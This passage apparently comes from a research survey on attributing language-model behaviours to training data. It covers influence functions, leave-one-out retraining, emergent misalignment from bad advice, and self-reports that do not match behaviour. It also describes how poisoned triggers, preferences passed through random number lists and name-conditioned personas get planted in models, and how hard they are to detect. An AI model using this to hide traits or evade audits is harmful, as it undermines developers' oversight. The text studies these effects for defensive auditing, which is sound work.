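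The improvement was also narrow. In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained the models to predict details of a single reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of detail rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its predictions of how it behaves across situations hardly improved, from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesise that the model's activity as it answers partly represents that reply, whereas no single answer represents a rate across many situations.

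A removable adapter avoids part of the problem, because the developer can switch it off and study the original model. The altered model still produces the reports, though, and the developer has to check them against the original model's behaviour.

Training can also change a model's self-report without changing its behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers about equally often. A change in self-report between two versions of a model is therefore weak evidence that its behaviour has changed.

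### Subliminally trained students

No one appears to have published an experiment that asks student models trained on a teacher's number lists whether or how the training changed them. The gap is notable because these students are the clearest examples of models that have a new tendency but whose training data contains nothing readable to explain it.

Researchers usually measure the student's preference by asking for its favourite animal, and a student that answers "cat" has in a sense reported that preference. But the researchers treat this answer as the behaviour itself, so they can't also use it to test whether the student can report that behaviour. The answer also doesn't show whether the student could report that the preference is new, or that it came from the number lists.

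Asking a student directly can also produce misleading answers, as with Feng and colleagues' students that answered "Qwen" and the students of cat-hating teachers that answered that they loved cats. Researchers can identify the trait without questioning the student. Hu and colleagues did so from the number lists, and Amjith and colleagues did so from the student's weights, but neither method shows what the student can report.

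A proper test would measure the preference through stories or recommendations, then separately ask the student whether fine-tuning had changed its tastes, and towards what. Students of teachers without a preference would be the baseline, and asking what AI models in general like would show whether the answer was specific to the student. If these students learn something close to a single steering vector, as Blank and colleagues propose, they might well name the animal, since one vector was enough for models to report their own risky choices and insecure code. They would have much less evidence about where the preference came from, because the number lists never mention an animal.

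## Tracing a behaviour to training examples and checking by retraining

Even if a model cannot explain where a tendency came from, a developer who has the training data can investigate by experiment. The most direct experiment is to leave out one example, retrain the model and measure how much the behaviour changes. Researchers call this change the example's leave-one-out effect.

### From leave-one-out to the influence function

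Let φ(θ) be a number that measures some behaviour of a model with weights θ, such as the log-probability that it names the owl as its favourite animal. If θ* stands for the weights after training on all n examples, and θ₋z for the weights after training on all of them except z, then

leave-one-out effect of z = φ(θ₋z) − φ(θ*)

Measuring this for every example takes n retrainings, which no one can afford for a large dataset. The influence function estimates it from the one model the developer already has. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the full derivation, which starts by changing the importance of z slightly instead of deleting it:

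θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z)

At ε = 0, these are the original weights. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the sum, which amounts to removing z. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ(ε), zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0

As ε changes, the weights have to move to keep this total at zero. Differentiating at ε = 0 shows how fast they move:

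H · dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing z barely moves them. Where it is nearly flat, the same push moves them much further. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, takes this into account. The chain rule then converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour, and setting ε = −1/n gives the estimate:

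effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

The mean of five numbers is an example that can be checked by hand. Suppose the training examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on each example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 4. If the behaviour of interest is θ itself, its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss, H, is also 1. For the example 10, the gradient of the loss is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that removing this example changes θ by (1/5) × (−6) = −1.2, to 2.8. The actual mean of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5.

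The estimate is too small because it extrapolates in a straight line from the effect of a tiny change to the effect of full removal. Here it gives four-fifths of the true effect for each of the five numbers, so it still ranks them correctly. With 5,000 numbers, the error would be only one part in 5,000.

### Approximations for large models

Influence functions come from statistics, where Frank Hampel developed them in 1974. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces their revival in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues first applied them to large language models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team found that the influence scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning.

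The main obstacle is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every weight. A single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million weights, so its part of H would have about 280 trillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways around this:

- Gradient similarity leaves H out. It scores an example by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the behaviour.
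- TrackStar replaces H with a table of how gradients vary together across training examples and test questions. This reduces the weight of directions that many of the test questions share.
- K-FAC approximates H one layer at a time, using one small table for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. For the matrix above, the two tables have about 34 million entries in total. A refinement called EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the scale of each direction.

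These shortcuts do not address a more basic problem. The derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but developers usually stop training neural networks before that point. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case H⁻¹ may not exist or may give meaningless results. The usual repair, as Zhu and Cangelosi describe it, replaces H with G + λI, where G is an approximation of H that never curves downwards and λ is a small positive number that adds curvature in every direction. The calculation then works, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

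MAGIC avoids the assumption about the minimum by differentiating through every update of the training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested it on small models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. They removed subsets of the data, retrained, and correlated the predicted changes with the real ones. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed this, but the correlation with retraining was then only about 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was at least 0.86. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, which takes much less computation, gave correlations near zero on the same removals.

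Retraining is also a noisy standard to test against. Two runs on identical data can differ because of the random starting weights or the order of the examples, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of one example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) therefore warns that a method can match leave-one-out retraining more closely without being better at finding the relevant data.

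In Lee and colleagues' experiments, rankings of individual blocks of text barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.09) between runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The kinds of data that mattered were much more consistent, with worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts standing out in every run. When the researchers removed all the worked examples from a stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of randomly chosen data. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn that format. Still, a developer has better grounds for attributing a behaviour to a kind of data than to a particular document.

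### Which bad advice causes misalignment

The scores could work for arithmetic without working for dispositions. Paulo and colleagues tested them on one disposition, emergent misalignment, using the OLMo model that gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice.

The researchers collected ten answers from the misaligned model to each of 44 test questions, had another model judge them, and computed a gradient for the behaviour by contrasting the more misaligned answers with the less misaligned ones. Without that contrast, the gradient might only have picked out training examples that resemble advice in general. They then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained. They repeated each retraining 12 times with different random seeds and data orders because results varied between runs.

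For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that judges how harmful a text is without using the model under study.

| 20% of the data removed | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
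| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

All the examples in this dataset are bad advice, so WildGuard may have had little basis for ranking them. To test this, Paulo and colleagues made a second dataset that was half good advice. WildGuard gave a bad example a higher score than a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Filtering by WildGuard's scores now changed the misalignment rate too, but the researchers report that filtering by EK-FAC's scores still worked better. This suggests that how harmful an example looks is an imperfect guide to how much misalignment it causes.

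The scores were informative across the whole ranking. The researchers trained models on separate tenths of the data. Training on the highest-scoring tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the lowest-scoring tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

But removal had only a modest effect. A model trained without the most influential fifth of the data still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so the disposition did not come from a small group of bad examples. Training on a random 5% of the data even produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. In such a redundant dataset, removing any single example would probably have almost no effect, although the examples together clearly cause the behaviour.

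A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all of them. The least influential examples therefore taught the narrow task less well, which may partly explain why they caused less misalignment on other subjects.

Scores worked best on the model that produced them. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the gap between the effects of removing the most and least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. For car advice, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, but for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Lee and colleagues found far less agreement between runs,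 perhaps because they trained their models from scratch, whereas fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained model.

Paulo and colleagues also say they found no convincing explanation for why some examples are more influential than others. The most influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but ranking the data by these qualities changed misalignment less than ranking it by influence.

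Removal has worked less well for declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often four open models do this. For each model, they used influence functions to select 2.5% of its fine-tuning data, then either deleted those examples or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes were the opposite of those predicted. Changing the weight by other amounts did not help.

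The same examples had a much stronger effect when Luo and colleagues kept the questions but rewrote the answers. Replacing the answers with refusals made the models decline more often, and replacing them with confident answers made them decline less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had less effect, so the scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. The result shows how a developer could change the tendency, but it is weak evidence about which examples produced it, because a rewritten example teaches the model something the original did not.

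Deletion worked less well here than in the study of bad advice, perhaps partly because Paulo and colleagues removed eight times as large a share of the data in that study. The bad-advice examples also all pushed the model in roughly the same direction, which is less likely in ordinary fine-tuning data.

### Scoring examples against a trait

An influence function needs a precise measure of the behaviour, and the usual choice is the model's loss on a particular answer. That loss depends on every word of the answer, including words that have nothing to do with the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace it with a direction v in the model's internal activity that represents the trait, such as the "evil" direction that other researchers have used to steer models:

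influence on the trait ≈ ∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here a(x) is the model's activity at one layer for a test prompt x, so v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is active. The rest of the formula is unchanged except for the constant 1/n, which does not affect the ranking.

In one example, a fine-tuned model advised someone seeking revenge to buy a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence linked it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

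Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets. Half of the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths problems. They scored the examples, filtered the data, retrained and had a model rate how evil the retrained models' answers were. Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A model trained on the whole insecure-code dataset had an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on only the most influential examples produced scores about ten times as high. Including the harmless half had apparently suppressed much of the insecure code's effect.

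A much cheaper version of the method, called a vector filter, skips the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates the trait direction:

score = v · a(z)

Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds this way, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also needs a compute-intensive approximation of H beforehand. The filter worked well for medical advice and opinions, but sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the maths problems. A likely reason is that the model does not represent a wrong calculation as evil, even if training on many of them makes it act that way. Gradients can capture this effect because they estimate what the training step would do. The faster filter is therefore least reliable on the examples that are hardest to spot by reading.

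All versions of the method require the auditor to choose a trait first, so they can only help trace a trait that someone has already thought to look for.

### Scores for random numbers

Long and Paulo changed the favourite animal of Llama 3.2 1B by training it on about 20,000 lists of random numbers, with each number drawn uniformly between 0 and 999. Unlike bad maths, these lists contain no mistakes that a careful reader could find. For each number in the replies, the researchers then took the dot product of two gradients to estimate how much training on it would push the model towards answering "elephant" instead of 16 other animals.

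Next, they trained the original model again on the same lists but masked 27% of the numbers. A masked number stays in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Before any training, the model named the elephant in 17% of its answers. Masking the numbers that pushed most strongly against elephants raised this to 80%, and masking those that pushed most strongly towards them reduced it to almost zero. Masking random numbers made almost no difference.

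The method worked in both directions for nearly all of the 17 animals Long and Paulo tried. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54%, but the rate for polar bears barely changed. When they masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% at one end of the ranking to 50% at the other, so the effect did not depend on a few special numbers.

The scores had to come from a model that had already trained on the numbers. When the researchers used the original model to compute them, masking the numbers that pushed the model away from elephants raised the rate to only 25–28%. This makes it harder for developers to screen a dataset before using it, because the more accurate scores require a training run first.

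The experiment also shows a weakness in using removal to find the source of a behaviour. Training on all the numbers left the elephant rate near its original 17%, presumably because the effects of different numbers cancelled out. The dataset as a whole therefore gave the model no preference for elephants, and the original rate came from earlier training. Yet masking selected numbers could bring the rate down to nearly zero. An auditor who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that those numbers had caused the preference.

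Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original one guards against this mistake. In the study of bad advice, the original OLMo model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, so nearly all the misalignment must have come from the fine-tuning.

### Facts and grammar, where researchers can check the answer

In most studies of dispositions, nobody knows in advance which examples the scores ought to find. Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment in which they did know, using facts and rules of grammar. It has three steps:

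1. Isolate a property by splitting the training text into sentences that contain it and sentences that do not.
2. Train one model on all the text and another on only the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores for those questions and check whether the highest-scoring sentences contain the property.

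Each grammar test compares a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one, so that sentences about boys or injuries in general would not score highly. The table shows results for models they trained on about 5 billion tokens. The last column gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the property, using the best of the three approximations.

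| Property | Accuracy with all the text | Accuracy without the property | Top ten containing the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 86% | 54% | about half |
| Word order in certain questions | 59% | 45% | about half |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% |

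Guessing would score 50% on each of the four kinds of grammar test and almost nothing on the facts. K-FAC did best on all four, and TrackStar did best on the facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

A simple keyword search found sentences with "himself" and similar words every time. It matched the best influence method on questions but did worse on everything else. Influence scores therefore add the most over keyword search when the relevant sentences don't share obvious words with the test.

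Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, does not contain "himself", but it may help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues looked for such indirect support for 15 rules of grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing the most influential of the less obvious sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did. Checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, even though the models were small.

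Facts were much harder to trace. To remove a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers took out every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and any that mentioned only one of them if that name was uncommon. Accuracy on all the facts fell by only about three percentage points. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the model got only 261 right when trained with the sentences and wrong when trained without them. A model can sometimes get a fact right without those sentences, from a general bias towards a common answer or from related facts.

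Even for those 261 facts, only 19% of K-FAC's ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names, and 66% mentioned just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored highly, partly because the researchers had scaled all the gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

These results come from small models and a single random seed, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. The comparison between facts and grammar is more informative, because it shows that the scores' success depends heavily on what the auditor is trying to trace.

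### Why a disposition may have no examples to find

The three-step design works only if the model learns the property from particular training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues state this requirement and chose grammar rules that seemed to meet it. Even grammar rules can fail to meet it, as earlier work they describe shows. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every instance of phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, but their models still learned the construction to some extent from related phrases that remained.

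Dispositions often fail the requirement more completely. A researcher can sort sentences by whether they contain "himself", but cannot sort the owl-loving teacher's number lists by whether they convey a love of owls. Each list may push the student very slightly towards loving owls, and removing all the lists would leave no training data. Results from Paulo and colleagues suggest that all but 1% to 5% of the examples in the bad-advice dataset raise misalignment. These examples contribute to different degrees, so an auditor can rank them but cannot trace the misalignment to a small group. A tendency may also come from a combination of examples that have little effect separately, or from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

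If researchers don't already know which training examples produce a behaviour, they can only check the scores by removing or changing the examples selected by score and then retraining. This tests whether those examples matter, but not whether others matter just as much. Poor results for a disposition are therefore hard to interpret, because the method may have failed or there may have been no small set of examples to find.

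Some learned behaviours can be traced to particular training examples. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on science questions and poisoned some of the data so that a trigger in certain contexts led to a wrong answer. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. When they removed the tenth of the data that their best method scored highest and retrained the model, this fell to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. Removing a fifth of the bad career advice had a far smaller effect. A likely reason for the difference is that only the poisoned examples taught the model to respond to the trigger.

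### Different questions give different influences

Attribution methods often disagree about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned models. The methods were based on gradients, internal activity, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, but agreement between different kinds was low.

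It is tempting to put such disagreement down to approximation errors. Li and colleagues argue that much of it arises because the methods answer different questions. Any claim about influence depends on which behaviour someone measures, what they change about the example, and what training follows the change. The common methods differ on the last two:

| Method | Change to the example | Training that follows |
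|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Give it extra weight | One step from the finished model |
| Methods that follow the training run | Give it extra weight | Small effects added up along the run |
| Influence function | Give it very slightly more weight | The weights settle at a nearby minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Remove it | Full retraining |

Li and colleagues separated these differences from approximation error by using a simple image classifier whose loss has a single minimum, which let them compute the influences accurately. Removing an example still gave a different ranking from increasing its weight, and the ranking after one training step was nearly unrelated to the ranking after the model settled at a new minimum. Even perfectly accurate methods would therefore rank examples differently if they measured different effects.

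The measure of behaviour mattered just as much in another experiment, on Qwen3 8B, where some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that did not match the question. When the researchers measured behaviour by the score the model gave to an answer, attribution scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When they used the model's loss on the explanation instead, it scored only 0.11 to 0.13. The loss on the explanation worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. With gradient similarity, it scored 0.596, while the model's preference for one answer over its closest rival scored 0.242.

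No measure was best for every method and task. Li and colleagues recommend trying several measures that fit the behaviour and, where possible, checking the selected examples by changing the data and retraining.

The question "which examples made the model misaligned?" is imprecise until an auditor specifies how to measure the disposition and how to change the training data. The auditor could measure the probability of one harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers across many prompts, or the activity along an "evil" direction, and could delete the suspected examples or rewrite them. In the owl experiment, deleting a single number list would probably have no measurable effect, but replacing every list with one from a teacher without a favourite animal should remove the student's preference for owls. An auditor who only deleted lists one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered,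 even though together they caused the preference.

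## Effects that belong to a combination of examples

A leave-one-out effect, even if computed perfectly, measures only what happens when one example is removed and all the others stay. More accurate influence scores would therefore not help an auditor who deletes number lists one at a time.

### Duplicates that hide each other

Suppose a program labels a photo by copying the label of the most similar photo in its training set. For one test photo, the two closest matches are identical copies of an owl picture, and all the other training photos show cats. The program answers "owl". Deleting one copy doesn't change the answer, because the other is still the closest match, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Deleting both changes the answer to "cat".

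The effect of removing a group S has the same form as the effect of removing one example:

effect of removing S = φ(θ₋S) − φ(θ*)

Let φ be 1 when the answer is "owl" and 0 otherwise. The separate effects are both 0, but the joint effect is −1.

Redundancy can reduce every leave-one-out effect in a dataset to zero. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, illustrate this with a similar program that takes a vote among the five closest training examples. Only three examples had a nonzero effect, and none did after the researchers copied every example once.

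The Shapley value is less vulnerable to this problem. It averages the effect of adding an example over every possible order of adding the examples to the dataset. In the owl case, whichever copy comes first changes the answer, so each copy gets half the credit. But an exact calculation generally requires results for every possible subset of the data, which is infeasible for a fine-tuned language model.

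An average also doesn't show that a second copy of an example adds nothing once the first is included. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, compared two ways of choosing ten examples from data with ten groups of similar examples. The ten with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 of the groups. Ten chosen one at a time, each for what it added to those already chosen, covered 9.7.

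Researchers usually estimate the effect of a group of training examples by adding up the examples' influence scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that these sums correlated surprisingly well with the real effects, even when the sums were far from the right size. They warned that this correlation need not hold in general.

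It often fails for groups of similar examples, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, deliberately chose as a hard test. They add a term for every pair:

effect of removing S ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ δᵢᵀ C δⱼ

Iᵢ is the ordinary influence score of example i, δᵢ is the estimated change in the weights from removing it, and C describes how the measure of behaviour curves as the weights change. The new term is usually large when the two removals would move the weights in similar directions. In six tests on small models, adding the term raised the correlation with actual retraining by up to 0.67.

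Heo and colleagues also used the scores to choose 5% of a large pool of fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random examples. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.9. But the formula still starts from each example's separate effect, so if the estimated change in the weights is zero for both members of a pair, the estimate for the pair is zero too.

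An auditor also cannot always find the most important group by starting with the most important example. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to five points. One point changes the slope more than any other when removed alone, but it is not among the three points that change the slope most when removed together. Checking every group is rarely possible, since a dataset of 5,000 examples contains about 21 billion groups of three.

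### Ordinary bird names that bring out a 19th-century persona

Some training examples have little effect until a developer adds others. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the assistant gave an outdated name. The models showed the 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael's general questions, on subjects such as energy or immigration. When the researchers mixed in 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and the assistant gave a modern name, the rate rose to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma. It stayed low when James or Alice asked the general questions, so the persona depended on the prompt, as in conditional misalignment.

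Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Adding data also made training longer, so the researchers trained Gemma for the same number of steps on the same total number of examples, but with only 100 old names. The persona appeared in 7.7% of answers, so long training on mostly modern names is not enough. This control did not include equally long training on the 600 old names alone, but a parallel experiment tested a comparable case. A teacher told to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. A Qwen student trained on these lists alone never answered in German, even after as many steps as the largest mixture. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model wrote for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

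The reported persona rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Many of the rest contained old-fashioned fragments. Even if the true rates are about half as high, they are still far above the rates without the modern names.

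The effect also occurs in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and wrongly labelled 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training cannot explain the rise.

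Without the added pictures, the network called 83.5% of 0s to 4s with no patch a 7. This suggests that it had mostly connected the label 7 with the shapes of those digits, and that the added pictures, which were correctly labelled, ruled out that connection and left the patch as the best guide to the label.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. They use one feature for the task, such as naming a bird, and one for the cue, the name Michael. The fitted weights minimise

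Σ (y − w_task·u − w_cue·v)² + λ(w_task² + w_cue²)

Here u and v are the strengths of the task and cue features in an example, y is how much of the trait the example's source shows, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The task feature is assumed to be much stronger because it covers the whole kind of request and reply, while the cue is only a name.

Suppose every old-name example has a task feature of 3, a cue feature of 1 and a target of 1, and the penalty on the weights is tiny. Any weights for which 3w_task + w_cue = 1 fit these examples perfectly, so the penalty selects the smallest ones, which are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the cue. When Michael asks about immigration, the cue is present but the bird task is not, so the model predicts only 0.1 of the trait.

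If training also includes examples with a task feature of 3, a cue feature of 0 and a target of 0, the task's weight must fall to about zero to fit them. The old examples still have a target of 1, so the cue's weight must rise to 1. The model now shows the full trait when it answers Michael's question about immigration, although the added examples contain none of it.

The general result for the share of the trait that the model attributes to the cue is

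L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

There are n₁ examples with the cue and n₂ without it, and q measures how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constant a is the penalty λ divided by the square of the task feature, and c is λ divided by the square of the cue feature. In the illustration, c/a is 9, so L is 1/(1 + 0 + 9) = 0.1 without the added examples and about 1 with them.

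If q is 0, adding examples does nothing. This fits the finding that general instruction data almost never brought out the bird persona. Measurements inside two Qwen students from the German experiment also support the account. A student trained only on the German teacher's lists shifted slightly towards German on all prompts, though not enough to change its answers. A student trained on the mixture shifted about six times as much when the user was Michael, and hardly at all for other names.

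The formula predicts almost no effect from the cue examples alone, however many there are, but Gemma did learn to answer Michael in German from the teacher's lists alone when the set was large enough. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

They also point to a parallel in psychology. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of conditioning, two signals that always appear together compete to predict an outcome. If an animal repeatedly meets the stronger signal without the outcome, its association with that signal weakens and the other can become the main predictor.

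The same 600 old names are thus nearly harmless in one dataset and decisive in another. As a result, removing each part of the data in turn can't show how much of the persona is due to each part. Removing the modern names lowers Qwen's rate by about 64 percentage points. Removing the old names instead would probably lower it by about as much, because models trained only on modern names rarely show the persona. The two reductions add up to far more than the original 71.9%.

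Any single modern name probably has a leave-one-out effect near zero, because thousands of others provide the same contrast. An auditor who scored the examples one at a time, or searched them for old-fashioned language, would have no reason to suspect the modern names.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its training data during training. It writes answers, called rollouts. Software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The changed model then writes the next batch, so removing one rollout also changes the later ones.

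Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the leave-one-out effect for this case. They compare the final model with one from a run that skips a single use of a rollout and then continues, with the altered model generating its own later data. To avoid repeating the run, they estimate how the difference Δ in the weights develops:

Δ after a step ≈ A · (Δ before the step) + B · (Δ at the start of the round)

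A describes how a gradient step carries the difference forward, and B describes the effect of the different rollouts that the altered model writes. B does not apply within the round that contains the removed rollout, because the model has already written that round's data.

A rollout's effect can reverse over time. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some moves that steadied the craft appeared harmful after one round but helped in the long run. On two simulated robots, Liu and colleagues' estimates correlated with the results of actual retraining at about 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method that only compared gradients.

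Leaving out B made almost no difference, which suggests that a rollout's influence on later data may often be minor. But the check covered only two consecutive rounds, and all the correlations were low. Liu and colleagues note that this influence could matter more in other settings.

### A planted behaviour with a known source

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could find rollouts known to have strengthened a behaviour. Its test suite, BehaviorTrace, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples first taught the model the association, because GRPO can only reinforce answers the model sometimes writes. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, software gave extra reward to some rollouts containing QZXBT, and a successful method should pick out those rollouts.

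Retraining without the rewarded rollouts, in a closely matched earlier experiment, confirmed that they mattered as a group. The share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs, while removing equally many other rollouts did not change it. In one run the share was still about 65% without them, which Nautiyal attributes to the supervised examples, so both training stages contributed to the behaviour.

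At first, the attribution methods seemed to work. About 40% of the rollouts they selected had received the bonus, compared with about 9% expected by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any information about QZXBT, worked about as well. The likely reason is how GRPO compares a group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

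If four answers all get the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. If one gets 8 and the others get 0, their advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58, so the weights change. The bonus created such differences, so large gradients marked the steps where it was active. Among the early steps that changed the weights, every method was within about three percentage points of chance. The software had saved only one combined gradient per step, so the methods had almost no way to distinguish rollouts within a step.

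Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each of a set of new answers, because the training logs had not kept the original text. He tested whether each method ranked an answer containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group. By this stage, 82% to 93% of the answers contained the word, so those without it were unusual for the model. Ranking answers by their probability under the model did at least as well on this test as every gradient method.

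After a correction for this, the results varied between three runs with identical settings. Guessing would score 50%:

| Training run | Ranking by gradient direction | Ranking by gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 73% |
| Second | 62% | 52% |
| Third | 63% | 74% |

Direction measures how well an answer's gradient matches the gradient for producing QZXBT. When Nautiyal generated another set of answers from the second run's model, the score for direction fell from 62% to 53%, which was no longer clearly better than guessing. A researcher with only one run or one set of answers could have reached the opposite conclusion about whether the method works.

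In all three runs, the gradient for the tokens of QZXBT alone resembled a target gradient computed from places where the word occurred in real answers, with cosine similarities from 0.11 to 0.30. A target computed from artificial answers that began with the word did not work. In a whole answer, the gradients of the many other tokens probably obscure this similarity.

Scoring individual tokens may therefore be more promising than scoring whole rollouts, but QZXBT is an easy case because a text search would find it immediately. BehaviorTrace has so far covered only one small model and one planted word. Nautiyal leaves open whether the method would work for a tendency such as sycophancy, which can spread across a whole answer.

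## Auditing datasets and trained models

Attribution methods start from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. An auditor with a new dataset or model must often first find out what behaviour to look for.

### Recovering a hidden prompt from its data

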